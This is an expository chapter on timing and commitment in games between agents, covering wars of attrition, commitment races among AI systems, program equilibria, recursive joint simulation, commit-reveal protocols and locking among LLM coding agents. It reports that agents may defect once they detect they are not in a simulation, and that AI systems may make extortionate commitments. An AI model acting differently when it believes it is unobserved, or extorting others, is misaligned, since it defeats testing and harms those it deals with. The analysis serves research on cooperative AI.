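A player may also profit by waiting, until a rival moves and being last becomes a disadvantage. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives the example of two shops that sell the same product from old stock after its replacement cost has risen. Both will have to raise their prices eventually, but each makes money at the old price until then. If one raises its price first, customers switch to the other, which earns more but runs down its stock faster and may be unable to fill its orders. The model represents this risk as a penalty for being last.

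Suppose each shop earns 1 point per day while both keep the old price, and 2 per day once its rival has raised its price. Both must raise their prices by day 20, and the last to do so loses 5 points. For simplicity, the example leaves out what they earn afterwards. Each shop chooses its date in advance without seeing the other's, so this is a silent timing game.

No pair of definite dates is stable. If one shop plans to go first, it can earn more by going slightly later, as long as it still goes first. If both plan to go on the same day, each has an even chance of paying the penalty, so either gains by going slightly earlier.

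In the symmetric equilibrium, the shops therefore choose their dates at random. Let F be the probability that the rival has already raised its price, and f the rate at which F is rising. An extra day of waiting earns 1 if the rival hasn't moved and 2 if it has, or 1 + F on average. It also risks the penalty, at an expected cost of 5f. These are equal when

f = (1 + F)/5,

which takes F from 0 to 1 in 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 days. Both shops keep the old price until about day 16.5 and then raise it at a random time before day 20. Each averages 16.5 points, while players in the symmetric war of attrition average nothing.

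The result depends on the shops sticking to their dates. Once the rival has moved, the penalty is unavoidable and the old price still earns money, so a shop that could change its plan for free would want to keep the old price for longer. Stańczak and Struski argue that their equilibrium still holds if changing a date costs enough, as it might after a shop has advertised a sale or a factory has booked a maintenance crew. They suggest reserved computing time for AI as another application, but don't test the model with data.

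### What deadlines, waiting costs and assigned roles change

The effect of a deadline on a war of attrition depends on what happens when time runs out. Suppose the two agents that want the machine both lose it if neither withdraws in time. Each still gets 0 on average, because withdrawing immediately gives 0 and remains one of its best options. But if a coin toss assigns the machine after 2 minutes, neither withdraws, because each gains 6 points on average from the toss and loses only 2 by waiting for it. Together they lose 4 points instead of 12, and an immediate toss would avoid that loss too.

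A known end time can also determine who volunteers. Suppose two agents will share a failed server for another 60 minutes, and each would get 1 point for every minute it runs. Agent 1 would lose 2 points by restarting it and Agent 2 would lose 6, and both know this. With less than 6 minutes left, Agent 2 would lose more than it gained by restarting the server, so Agent 1 would restart it immediately if more than 2 minutes remained. Shortly before the 6-minute mark, Agent 2 would wait because it expects Agent 1 to act soon, so Agent 1 again gains nothing by delaying. The same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, so Agent 1 restarts the server at the start.

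Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) conclude in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* that, other things being equal, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will volunteer. A 2008 post on the blog Economic Logic describes two university departments where its writer saw this happen. But in *Volunteering a Public Service*, a laboratory test of the theory, people didn't treat the subgame-perfect strategies as the obvious way to play.

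Without a deadline, agents in a labour game would put off the work forever. In the earlier example, shortening the deadline from 10 steps to 5 would reduce the idle time from 7 steps to 2. Penalising agents for each step until the task is finished would give a lone agent a reason to start immediately, but several capable agents would then face a war of attrition.

Higher penalties for waiting generally shorten delays, but they don't necessarily reduce waste. If the idle fee for the machine doubles, the contest lasts 3 minutes instead of 6, but the agents still lose 12 points. The higher fee helps only if someone else is waiting for the machine or can use the fees. With the new data provider, both agents switch immediately after a successful test if delay reduces payoffs by more than about 30%, but they still average 10 points each. In the pricing game, doubling the penalty for being last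 makes the shops start raising prices around day 13 instead of day 16.5.

Assigning roles often works better. In the war of attrition, it avoids all the losses from waiting. It can help even when the assignment ignores useful information. In the restart example, where each agent privately knows how many points it would lose by doing the restart, the two agents together lose 8 points on average if they wait for a volunteer: 4 from the restart and 2 each from the delay. If one is chosen at random and acts immediately, the average loss is only 6, even though the other agent might have lost less by doing the job. Waiting could still be better if some agents would lose extremely large amounts by doing the restart, since a random choice would sometimes pick one of them.

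Roles also help agents learn from each other. If Agent 1 always decides about the data provider first and Agent 2 always waits, Agent 1 still averages 10 after a successful test, while Agent 2 averages 12.8. Similarly, *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) found that when two firms choose how fast to gather information and when to invest, their combined earnings are highest in an equilibrium where they behave differently.

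Assigning an agent a job doesn't give it a reason to start early, however. An agent that has to do all the work in a labour game alone is indifferent between starting now and starting at the last safe moment. Players also have to accept their assigned roles. In Kaplan and colleagues' fixed-order version, the second player could always avoid a clash by doing the opposite of the first, but both still entered in more than half of the rounds.

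## When agents choose who goes first

Sometimes neither the rules nor a designer fixes the order of moves. An agent can then commit early, wait to see what the other does, or make itself unable to respond. Each agent tries to get the position it prefers, and in Chicken this can leave both worse off than if they had tossed a coin to decide who went first. If agents can also predict each other or read each other's code, one of them may effectively go first even though it acts last.

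### Choosing early or late

*Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988; journal version 1990) introduced the standard model of how players choose the order of moves. Two players each commit to moving early or late, and each learns the other's choice before the game begins. If they chose the same time, they move simultaneously. Otherwise, the early player moves first, and the late player sees that move before responding.

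In Chicken, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1. If the agents play simultaneously and randomise, each averages 1.5. The choice of timing is therefore a game of its own, with Agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 picks early | Agent 2 picks late |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks early** | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent 1 picks late** | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Going early is better for each agent, whatever the other picks. Both therefore go early and end up in the simultaneous game, where they collide a quarter of the time. If they had tossed a coin to decide who leads, each would have averaged a payoff of 2.

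The same method works for the other games:

| Game | Leading | Following | Simultaneous | What the agents pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 4 | 4 | Makes no difference |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Both early |
| Format choice | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | One early, one late, but each wants to lead |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | One early, one late, either way round |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 | 0 | Both late |

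In matching pennies, both agents wait, so they also end up playing simultaneously. Unlike in Chicken, this doesn't reduce their combined payoff, because one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

In the stag hunt, both agents get 4 whichever goes first, so neither minds who leads. They still have to pick different times, which two identical programs can't do reliably. In the format choice, the agents also need to pick different times, but they disagree about who should be early. If they randomise, each picks early with probability 4/5 and gets 0.93 on average. This is more than the 2/3 they would get without the timing stage, but less than the 1 an agent would get by agreeing to follow.

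McAdams proved that every two-by-two game with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, has only one equilibrium outcome when players choose their timing. It doesn't matter whether they choose it simultaneously or in turn. Of the 78 distinct two-by-two games without tied payoffs, 60 have a single Nash equilibrium. Chicken, the stag hunt and the format choice have more than one, so their results depend on what the agents expect to happen if they move simultaneously.

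His main example has two US government agencies choosing between battery and solar research. The Department of Energy prefers to fund batteries whatever the defence research agency DARPA does, but its priority is for DARPA to fund solar. DARPA wants to fund the same project as the Department, ideally batteries. If they choose simultaneously, both fund batteries, which is DARPA's favourite outcome. If the Department could go first, it would fund solar, because DARPA would then do the same, and the Department prefers both funding solar to both funding batteries.

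DARPA can prevent this by requesting its money this year, which forces it to pick a project immediately. It gives up the chance to follow anyone because being able to respond would put it at a disadvantage.

Sometimes, though, players agree on the order. In one of McAdams's games, if we treat his rankings as points, simultaneous play gives each player an average of 2.5, while letting the second player lead gives them 4 and 3. Both players want the second player to lead, so they choose different times without conflict.

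### Committing to an action instead of a time

Hamilton and Slutsky also studied a version in which a player can move early only by committing to a specific action, without knowing whether the other player is also moving early. A player that waits sees any early action before choosing its own.

The two firms in the Stackelberg example face a price of 12 minus their total output. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009) explain in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* that this version of the game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In one, both firms produce the simultaneous-game quantity of 4 early. In the other two, one firm produces 6 early while its rival waits and then produces 3. If both tried to lead by producing 6, the price would fall to 0 and neither would earn anything.

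A small cost of producing early, such as the cost of storing goods, rules out the first equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to produce 4 early could wait, produce 4 anyway and save the cost. We would therefore expect one firm to lead and the other to follow. But in the laboratory experiments that Matsumura and colleagues cite, the leader-follower outcome was rare and the simultaneous one was common.

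They explain this with a mixed equilibrium. If going early costs 0.1, each firm goes early with probability 58% and produces about 4.4 when it does. If it costs 0.01, the probability rises to 84% and the output falls to about 4.1. As the cost approaches zero, both firms almost always go early and produce close to 4. The mixed equilibrium is also the only one in which both firms use the same strategy, so it suits players who have no way to settle who leads.

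*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) offers another explanation, which assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. With realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the leader-follower equilibria but allows a first mover to commit to an output between 4 and 6. A further explanation is that leading is less profitable when followers punish greedy leaders and reward moderate ones, as they learned to do in the experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann.

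The difference between the two versions matters for the stag hunt. If one agent starts the joint project early and the other waits, the first can expect the second to join. Fixing bugs early is never better than waiting, so agents have no reason to do it. If neither does, starting the project early guarantees a payoff of 4, and the agents no longer need to pick different times.

In Chicken, early commitment makes things worse. Suppose each agent can insist early or wait. (Yielding early is never better than waiting.) If only one insists, the other sees this and yields. If both wait, they play the simultaneous game and average 1.5. Let r be the probability that the other agent insists early. Then

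- insisting early gives 3(1 − r);
- waiting gives r + 1.5(1 − r).

These are equal when r = 0.6, and each agent averages only 1.2. Adding more rounds in which the agents can commit lowers the average further:

| Rounds for committing before the game | Average payoff to each | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 49% |

The average approaches 1, which is what a follower gets for certain. As in the launch game, the competition to go first uses up the whole advantage of doing so. The agents could avoid this if one always insisted early and the other always waited, but identical agents have no way to decide which of them takes which role.

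### The commitment race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in a contest of this kind. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, even if the threat was unprovoked. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in.

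Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have done. In Chicken, an agent that learns its opponent will insist does best to yield, but if it commits to insisting before finding out, the opponent may have to yield instead. Time spent thinking gives others a chance to commit first, so agents may commit before they understand the situation. If two agents each commit to insisting without knowing what the other has done, both get 0.

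Reputation usually restrains people from giving in to bullies, because someone who hands over their lunch money once can expect to lose it again. Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems might be less restrained because they could commit permanently by changing their own code, they might find it easier to prove that they had done so, and some might be hard to retaliate against.

Agents can clash even without bad intentions. In one of his examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

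The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can divide the same resource differently. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 hours on a processor. Each hour an agent can use is worth 1 point to it, but Agent 2 has only 5 hours of work. The Nash solution gives each agent 5 hours, because that maximises the product of their points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Agent 1 about 6.7 hours and Agent 2 about 3.3, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If each agent has committed to the solution that gives it more time, their claims add up to 11.7 hours, though only 10 are available, and each regards the other as a bully.

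Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held and doesn't predict that such disasters will happen by default. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already described the basic problem in 1984. If everyone's dispositions were visible, a person could gain by becoming someone who always carries out threats. The best defence would be to become someone who always ignores them. But if someone still threatened such a person, perhaps because they forgot that the person had changed, both would suffer the consequences.

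One objection is that a commitment has no effect on someone who doesn't learn of it. In a game of Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel won't influence a blindfolded opponent. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing away the wheel, and they are back in the simultaneous game with an average of 1.5 each. Agents could therefore defend themselves by refusing to look. This only works if the other side knows they aren't looking, because an agent that expects its opponent to look may still commit.

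### What "first" means when agents predict each other

Kokotajlo notes that who goes "first" in a commitment race depends on which commitments each agent has learned about when it chooses, not on which agent commits earlier in time. Suppose a company predicts that a rival's Agent 1, due in June, will always insist, so it programs its own Agent 2, released in January, to yield. Although Agent 1 didn't exist when the company made that decision, it has the leader's advantage, because Agent 2's choice depends on Agent 1's and not the other way round.

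*Logical Time*, by the researcher Abram Demski, describes one computation as later in logical time than another if it depends on the other's result. For example, a chess player might imagine moving a bishop, see that this would lose, and decide against it. The player is then logically later than the imagined game, even though nobody plays that game. Similarly, an agent that predicts another's choice places itself later than that choice.

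Moving later is an advantage in matching pennies, so each agent wants to predict the other, but in Chicken it can be better to move earlier. An agent that always gives its best reply may then do worse by thinking more, because it yields when it correctly predicts that the other won't. It might do better if it never made the prediction, or if it could make the prediction without changing its choice.

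Demski presents the idea as an aid to intuition and discourages attempts to define it formally. The idea doesn't always put agents in a definite order. Two agents that have studied similar agents in similar situations can predict each other fairly well, so each is in some sense later than the other. An agent that predicts another without running its full computation can also be wrong.

He also suggests that in logical time every game is a repeated game. Before choosing, an agent can consider simpler versions of the situation, including one where both players have had less time to think. It could then reciprocate what the other player did in those versions, even if the two meet only once. But the agents might not consider the same versions, so they could disagree about what there is to reciprocate.

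### Refusing some unfair demands

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents can share 10 points if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. Agent 2 thinks 5 each is fair, but Agent 1 has committed to demanding 6. Agent 2 could accept and get 4, but under Yudkowsky's policy it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Agent 1 then averages slightly less than 5 points (6 × 5/6 = 5), so it gains nothing by demanding more than the fair share.

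The same rule works for any larger demand:

| Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 accepts just under | Agent 1 averages just under | Agent 2 averages just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

Agent 1 can't escape this by committing earlier, because Agent 2's response depends on the size of the demand and not on when Agent 1 made it. Agent 2 refuses a slightly unfair demand only occasionally, so a dispute over 1 point doesn't become a major conflict.

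A similar policy would work in Chicken. An agent facing an opponent that has committed to insisting could insist too, with a probability slightly above 1/3. The opponent's average payoff would then be slightly below the average of 2 that each agent would get by tossing a coin for the lead.

Once Agent 1 has demanded 6, Agent 2 would get more by accepting every time than by following this policy, so refusing is not a best reply. The policy benefits Agent 2 only if it discourages such demands in the first place, which requires Agent 1 to know or predict the policy and care about the result. Defenders of the commitment-race argument grant that well-designed agents might follow such a policy, but worry that developers could build agents that always give a best reply, as standard game theory recommends.

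More basically, the agents may disagree about what is fair. In the processor example, Agent 1 sincerely believes it should get 6.7 of the 10 hours, while Agent 2 believes it should get 5. Under Yudkowsky's policy, Agent 2 accepts Agent 1's demand just under three-quarters of the time. Agent 1 then averages about 5 hours and Agent 2 about 2.5, so a quarter of the total value is lost. This is much better than permanent conflict, but neither agent gets what it considers fair.

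Agent 1 could also respond in kind, by committing to punish any agent whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. If Agent 2 gives in to such punishments, Agent 1 has won the race at a higher level. If both adopt this policy, their commitments clash again. The best policy for an agent depends on how it expects the agents it meets to behave, and agents with different expectations may never settle on the same policy. Yudkowsky said he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he couldn't derive one from first principles.

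### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other's code don't need to guess each other's policies. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs an action. Players submit their programs simultaneously, but the programs' actions are neither simultaneous nor turn-based, because each action can depend on the other.

Players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if they submit programs that can read each other's text. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 10. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 4, so neither gains by changing its program. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It is fragile, because a single extra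 space in one program would make both defect.

Program 1 could also simulate Program 2 and copy its choice, a sort of instant tit-for-tat. But if Program 2 works the same way, it has to simulate Program 1, which simulates Program 2, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. Each program above it in the chain copies that result, so both real programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε. The defector then averages 14ε + 4(1 − ε), or 4 + 10ε. Cooperating would earn it 10, so defecting pays more only if ε is above 0.6.

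**FairBot**, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, uses proof instead of simulation. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to cooperate first. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The argument has three steps:

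1. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If that statement were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can verify this by examining the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

The two programs don't have to be written the same way, so FairBot is less fragile than a comparison of texts. But a small change in its logic can lead to mutual defection, even if the change seems generous. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, and it meets its own copy, the same argument lets each prove that the other will defect, so both do.

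Letting programs read each other's code doesn't end commitment races. In Chicken, a player could submit a program that always insists. An opposing program that reads this code and gives its best reply will yield, so the first player gets 3. If both players submit the program that always insists, each gets 0. The race now happens when the players write their programs, since neither can see what the other will submit.

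### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes a method in which agents watch simulations of their own meeting. If a device simulates two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma once and shows the result to the real agents, both still defect. Having seen a simulation, they know that they are real and that their choices can't influence anyone else's.

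The method works if the simulated agents have the same device. Each time a pair of agents is about to play, the device either runs a simulation of the whole situation, with probability p, or refuses. If it refuses, the agents have to choose immediately. Otherwise, they first see the results of all the simulations below them. If the device runs two levels of simulation, for example:

1. The innermost pair sees no earlier results and chooses.
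2. The middle pair sees that result and chooses.
3. The real pair sees both results and chooses. Only its choice counts.

No agent can tell whether it is real or simulated. An agent that defects may therefore be revealing its defection to the pair above it. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. At any level, the probability that an agent is real is 1 − p. If it is real, it gets 14 by defecting. If it is simulated, the pairs above it see its defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 4. Defecting therefore gives an average of

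14(1 − p) + 4p = 14 − 10p,

compared with 10 for cooperating. Cooperation is stable if p is at least 0.4.

This is the calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with p in place of the discount factor δ. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are equivalent in general. The chance that exactly k simulations run is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of the payoff k rounds after the first in a repeated game. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last. All agents see the same simulated history, so they can't disagree about what to reciprocate, whereas in Demski's informal version they might.

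The folk theorem also carries over, including for games with more than two players. Its drawbacks carry over as well. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one agent can extort another, for example by demanding the right to defect whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use the device only if each gains by it. That would rule out results worse than ordinary play, but the results could still be unequal.

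The device also can't have a known maximum number of simulations. An agent that saw the maximum would know it was real and defect. The agents one level down would expect this, and cooperation would unravel as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

An agent that cooperates with its copy because the copy will probably make the same choice is relying on a disputed theory of rational choice. Cooperation through recursive joint simulation doesn't depend on that theory, because a simulated agent's choice affects what the real agents see.

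### What present AI systems can satisfy

These methods need different kinds of transparency:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Committing early, or refusing some unfair demands | The other agent knows or predicts the policy before it chooses |
| Comparing texts | Each program can read all of the other's code, and both players chose the same text |
| Simulating with a random stop | Each program can run the other |
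| FairBot | Each program can read the other's code and prove things about its behaviour |
| Recursive joint simulation | A trusted device can run both agents, and neither can tell simulation from reality |

Short conventional programs can meet all of these requirements. Software can already analyse other software to some extent. In a 2016 DARPA contest, programs found and repaired security flaws in other programs without human help, although finding a flaw is easier than proving how a program will behave in every case.

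Agents based on large language models are much less transparent. Kovarik and colleagues note that one could treat such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt and its sampling settings. But companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so a rival's agent can't read them or run its own copy of the model. Even when the weights are public, the prompt may not be. And no one has a practical way to prove from billions of weights what a model will do in a negotiation, so a FairBot would usually find no proof and defect.

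The main difficulty with simulating agents is keeping them from noticing that they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, because a software agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, which a simulation can reproduce exactly. Developers also routinely test simple programs that can't tell a test from real use. Kovarik and colleagues are responding to people who argue that it is impossible, for example because a simulated mind couldn't be conscious and a conscious agent would know the difference.

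They take the practical difficulties more seriously. In their favourable example, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity only if the other does too. Each authorises a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and submits a program that reads the results of the nested simulations and outputs an amount to donate. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. If her computer is secure, the programs cannot detect whether they are top-level or simulated.

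If Alice's and Bob's agents instead had to send the money from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing replica of the banks' websites. An agent that can browse the web, check the date or send messages has many more ways to detect a simulation. Once it is sure that it is real, it gains by defecting, and the simulations will not have revealed that it would. If real agents recognised 10% of the time that they were real, their partners could expect them to defect at least that often, even if they had cooperated in every simulation.

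## Choosing and enforcing a structure for AI agents

The designer of a multi-agent system can often decide whether the agents choose without seeing each other's moves, take turns, or race to act first. The software then has to enforce that structure even though messages arrive at different times, agents crash, and an agent may quit once it sees that it is losing.

### One example under five structures

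In the format choice, two firms' agents get 2 and 1 if they agree on format A, 1 and 2 if they agree on B, and nothing if they disagree. The table shows their average payoffs under five rules:

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed choices, each agent randomising separately | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| First message binds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait until one gives in | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 always leads | 2 | 1 | 3 |
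| Coin toss for the lead | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The figure for **sealed choices** is for agents with no shared convention or coin flip to coordinate their choices. With either one, they could agree every time and get a total of 3.

A fixed leader produces 3 if the follower sees the leader's choice correctly, the leader can't change it, and the follower gives its best reply. For the coin toss, we also have to assume that the toss is fair and doesn't lower either agent's payoff, and that both agents follow the result.

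If the **first message binds**, each agent has a reason to spend on speed. Leading is worth 1 point more than following, so neither will spend more than 1. Suppose the agent that spends more always gets its message in first, and neither can recover its spending. If Agent 2's spending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Agent 1 wins the extra point with probability s by spending s, so its average gain equals its spending. Every amount from 0 to 1 is then equally good for Agent 1, and the same reasoning applies to Agent 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose their spending at random in this way. Each spends half a point on average, which reduces their combined total from 3 to 2. If the agents couldn't buy speed and luck decided whose message arrived first, the total would stay at 3.

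If they **wait until one gives in**, the prize is the same extra point, and in a symmetric war of attrition their combined losses from waiting equal the whole prize on average. This assumes that delay hurts both agents equally, that there is no deadline, and that neither is the obvious one to give in.

A coin toss therefore looks best for two agents that value the formats in this way. It is less attractive when one format is better and only its sponsor knows. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, describes how firms with a stake in one technology may argue for it in technical standards committees or hold out until the other side concedes. Holding out wastes time, but it also helps to select the better proposal, which a coin can't do. Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice may be better or worse than holding out, and that a neutral party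 can improve on both by breaking deadlocks, even if it knows nothing about the proposals' quality.

Talking first can also be better than letting the first mover decide. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared a committee that negotiates before anyone commits with a market in which one firm makes an irrevocable choice and hopes others follow. In their model, the committee was slower but did better overall, and a hybrid that allowed both talks and unilateral moves did better still.

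### Keeping choices sealed

The simplest way to make a game simultaneous is to use a trusted collector. Each agent sends its choice to the collector, which accepts no changes and publishes all the choices together after the deadline. The collector should also keep arrival times private, since a quick answer may hint at what an agent chose. The agents have to trust the collector not to leak a choice, and nobody can play if it breaks down.

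Two agents that don't trust a collector can use commit-reveal, a protocol in which they first lodge sealed, binding choices and only then open them. The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of text. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the text, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it or find a second text with the same one. The protocol has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a format and draws a long random number.
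2. It hashes a text containing its name, the number of the round, its choice and the random number, and sends only the hash.
3. Once both agents have received a hash, each sends the text it hashed.
4. Each agent hashes the text it has received and checks the result against the earlier hash. If they match, the choice stands.

Without the random number, Agent 2 could work out which format Agent 1 chose. There are only two, so it could hash the text for A and the text for B and see which result matched Agent 1's message.

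Including each agent's name in the text it hashes prevents copying. In matching pennies, the monitor wins by picking the same server as the other agent. Without names, the monitor could submit the other agent's hash as its own, wait for that agent to reveal the text behind it, and then reveal the same text. It would win every time without having to work out the other agent's choice from the hash. Including the round number similarly stops an agent from reusing a hash from an earlier round.

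Commit-reveal needs two exchanges of messages where a collector needs one, and both agents have to stay online for the second.

### When an agent refuses to open

One agent usually reveals its choice first. The second agent then knows the result and can refuse to reveal its own choice if the result is unfavorable.

Suppose a void round of matching pennies pays both agents 0, and Agent 2 always opens its sealed choice last. If it opens only when it has won, it averages 1/2 a point per round instead of 0, at Agent 1's expense. The seal still prevents Agent 2 from changing its choice, but the rule that a missing choice voids the round lets it avoid every loss.

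One remedy is to count a refusal as a loss. Another is to take a deposit from each agent before the round and keep it if the agent hasn't opened by a deadline. The deposit has to be larger than the most an agent could save by refusing, which in matching pennies is 1 point, the difference between a void round and a loss.

Allowing replays creates the same temptation. If an agent that lost a coin toss for the lead could void the result and toss again, it would trade a certain 1 point for an average of at least 1.5. A deposit of more than half a point would prevent this.

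Deposits have drawbacks of their own:

- Somebody has to hold the money and decide who was late. This party never needs to see a choice before its owner opens it, so the agents trust it with less than they would a collector.
- A crashed agent looks the same as one that refuses. A short deadline punishes honest agents with slow connections, while a long one lets an agent hold up its rival and keep the rival's deposit tied up.
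- If a lost deposit goes to the other agent, that agent gains by blocking its rival's messages. If nobody receives the deposit, this motive disappears, but an honest agent gets no compensation for a void round.

### Tossing a coin without a referee

Two agents can use sealed choices as a coin toss to decide who leads. Agent 2 seals a 0 or a 1, Agent 1 announces a 0 or a 1, and Agent 2 then opens its seal. If the numbers match, Agent 1 leads; otherwise, Agent 2 does. The result is fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

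However, Agent 2 learns the result first. Suppose that when Agent 2 goes silent, Agent 1 tosses its own coin to decide who leads. Agent 2 can then open its seal if it has won and go silent if it has lost, which gives it a second toss. It leads with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages between two parties can completely remove this kind of advantage. At any point in the exchange, each agent has a default result, which it would settle on if the other went silent. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so for a fair coin they agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so some message must raise the chance of agreement by a noticeable amount.

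A cheating agent can play honestly until just before it has to send that message and then check its own default. If the default is favorable, it sends the message, which makes the other agent's default more likely to match, and then goes silent. Otherwise, it goes silent without sending the message.

With r rounds of messages, a cheat can always shift the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, later gave a protocol that limits the shift to about 1/(4r) when r is large, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Simpler methods toss many coins and take the majority, but their bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. In the toss for the lead, shifting the odds by 0.01 gains a cheat 0.01 points. With 100 rounds, a cheat could gain at least 0.001 points, and the Moran, Naor and Segev protocol would limit the gain to roughly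 0.0025. The paper leaves the design of a more practical version as an open problem.

The format choice has a much simpler solution. Each agent wants to lead, and both know this, so they can agree that whoever stops responding has to follow. Agent 2 then gains nothing by refusing to open a losing toss. This is consistent with Cleve's theorem, because an agent can still change the result by quitting, but only in its rival's favour. The theorem matters more when nobody knows which result a cheat would prefer, or when the agents can't establish who stopped responding. An attacker that controls the network could cut off an honest agent and make it look like the quitter.

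A group can do better if most of its members are honest. Moran and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist for an honest majority, provided every member can broadcast to all the others. But Cleve extended his limit to groups in which half the members are faulty, so adding members helps only if enough of them are independent. For example, if one firm runs three of the five agents, it can control a majority.

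Agents without a referee can also commit in small steps, which limits the damage if one of them quits. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side gives up some weapons only after checking that the other has done the same. Software agents could take turns adding lines of code that rule out harmful actions. The steps have to be arranged so that neither agent ever gains by stopping. Some games don't allow such an arrangement, and it can be very hard to compute whether a particular game does.

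### Enforcing turns

A turn-based system needs a way to stop agents from acting out of turn. The usual tool is a lock, a record that gives one agent sole use of a resource until that agent releases it. A token works similarly for a whole group of agents, which pass it along in a set order and may act only while holding it.

Language-model agents can be bad at using locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Agents with equal roles chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Some failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

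A narrower lock causes less waiting. In a project at Anthropic, parallel Claude agents claimed each task by writing a small text file in a shared repository. This kind of lock delays only agents that want the same task, while Cursor's lock could delay every agent.

Agents that need several locks at once can deadlock, like the dining philosophers. They can avoid this by always requesting locks in the same numbered order. The agent holding the highest-numbered lock in use then never waits for a lock that another agent holds, so at least one agent can always proceed.

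A lock should expire after a set time so that an agent that crashes can't hold it forever. But a slow agent may resume after its lock has expired and overwrite the next holder's work. The system can prevent this by numbering locks in the order it issues them and rejecting any change that arrives with an old number.

Cursor also tried optimistic concurrency control, which uses no locks. Any agent could read the file, but the system rejected an agent's change if someone else had altered the file since that agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but it creates a timing game in which the first agent to finish wins and the others have to redo their work. If an agent needs 10 minutes to prepare a change, and others alter the same file at random times, once every 5 minutes on average, its change will succeed only about 14% of the time. Faster agents will lose less work.

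Neither method fixed the agents' habit of avoiding difficult tasks. Cursor eventually gave them different roles. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that planners divided up the work, and workers completed the tasks in their own copies of the code without talking to one another. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The final system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour.

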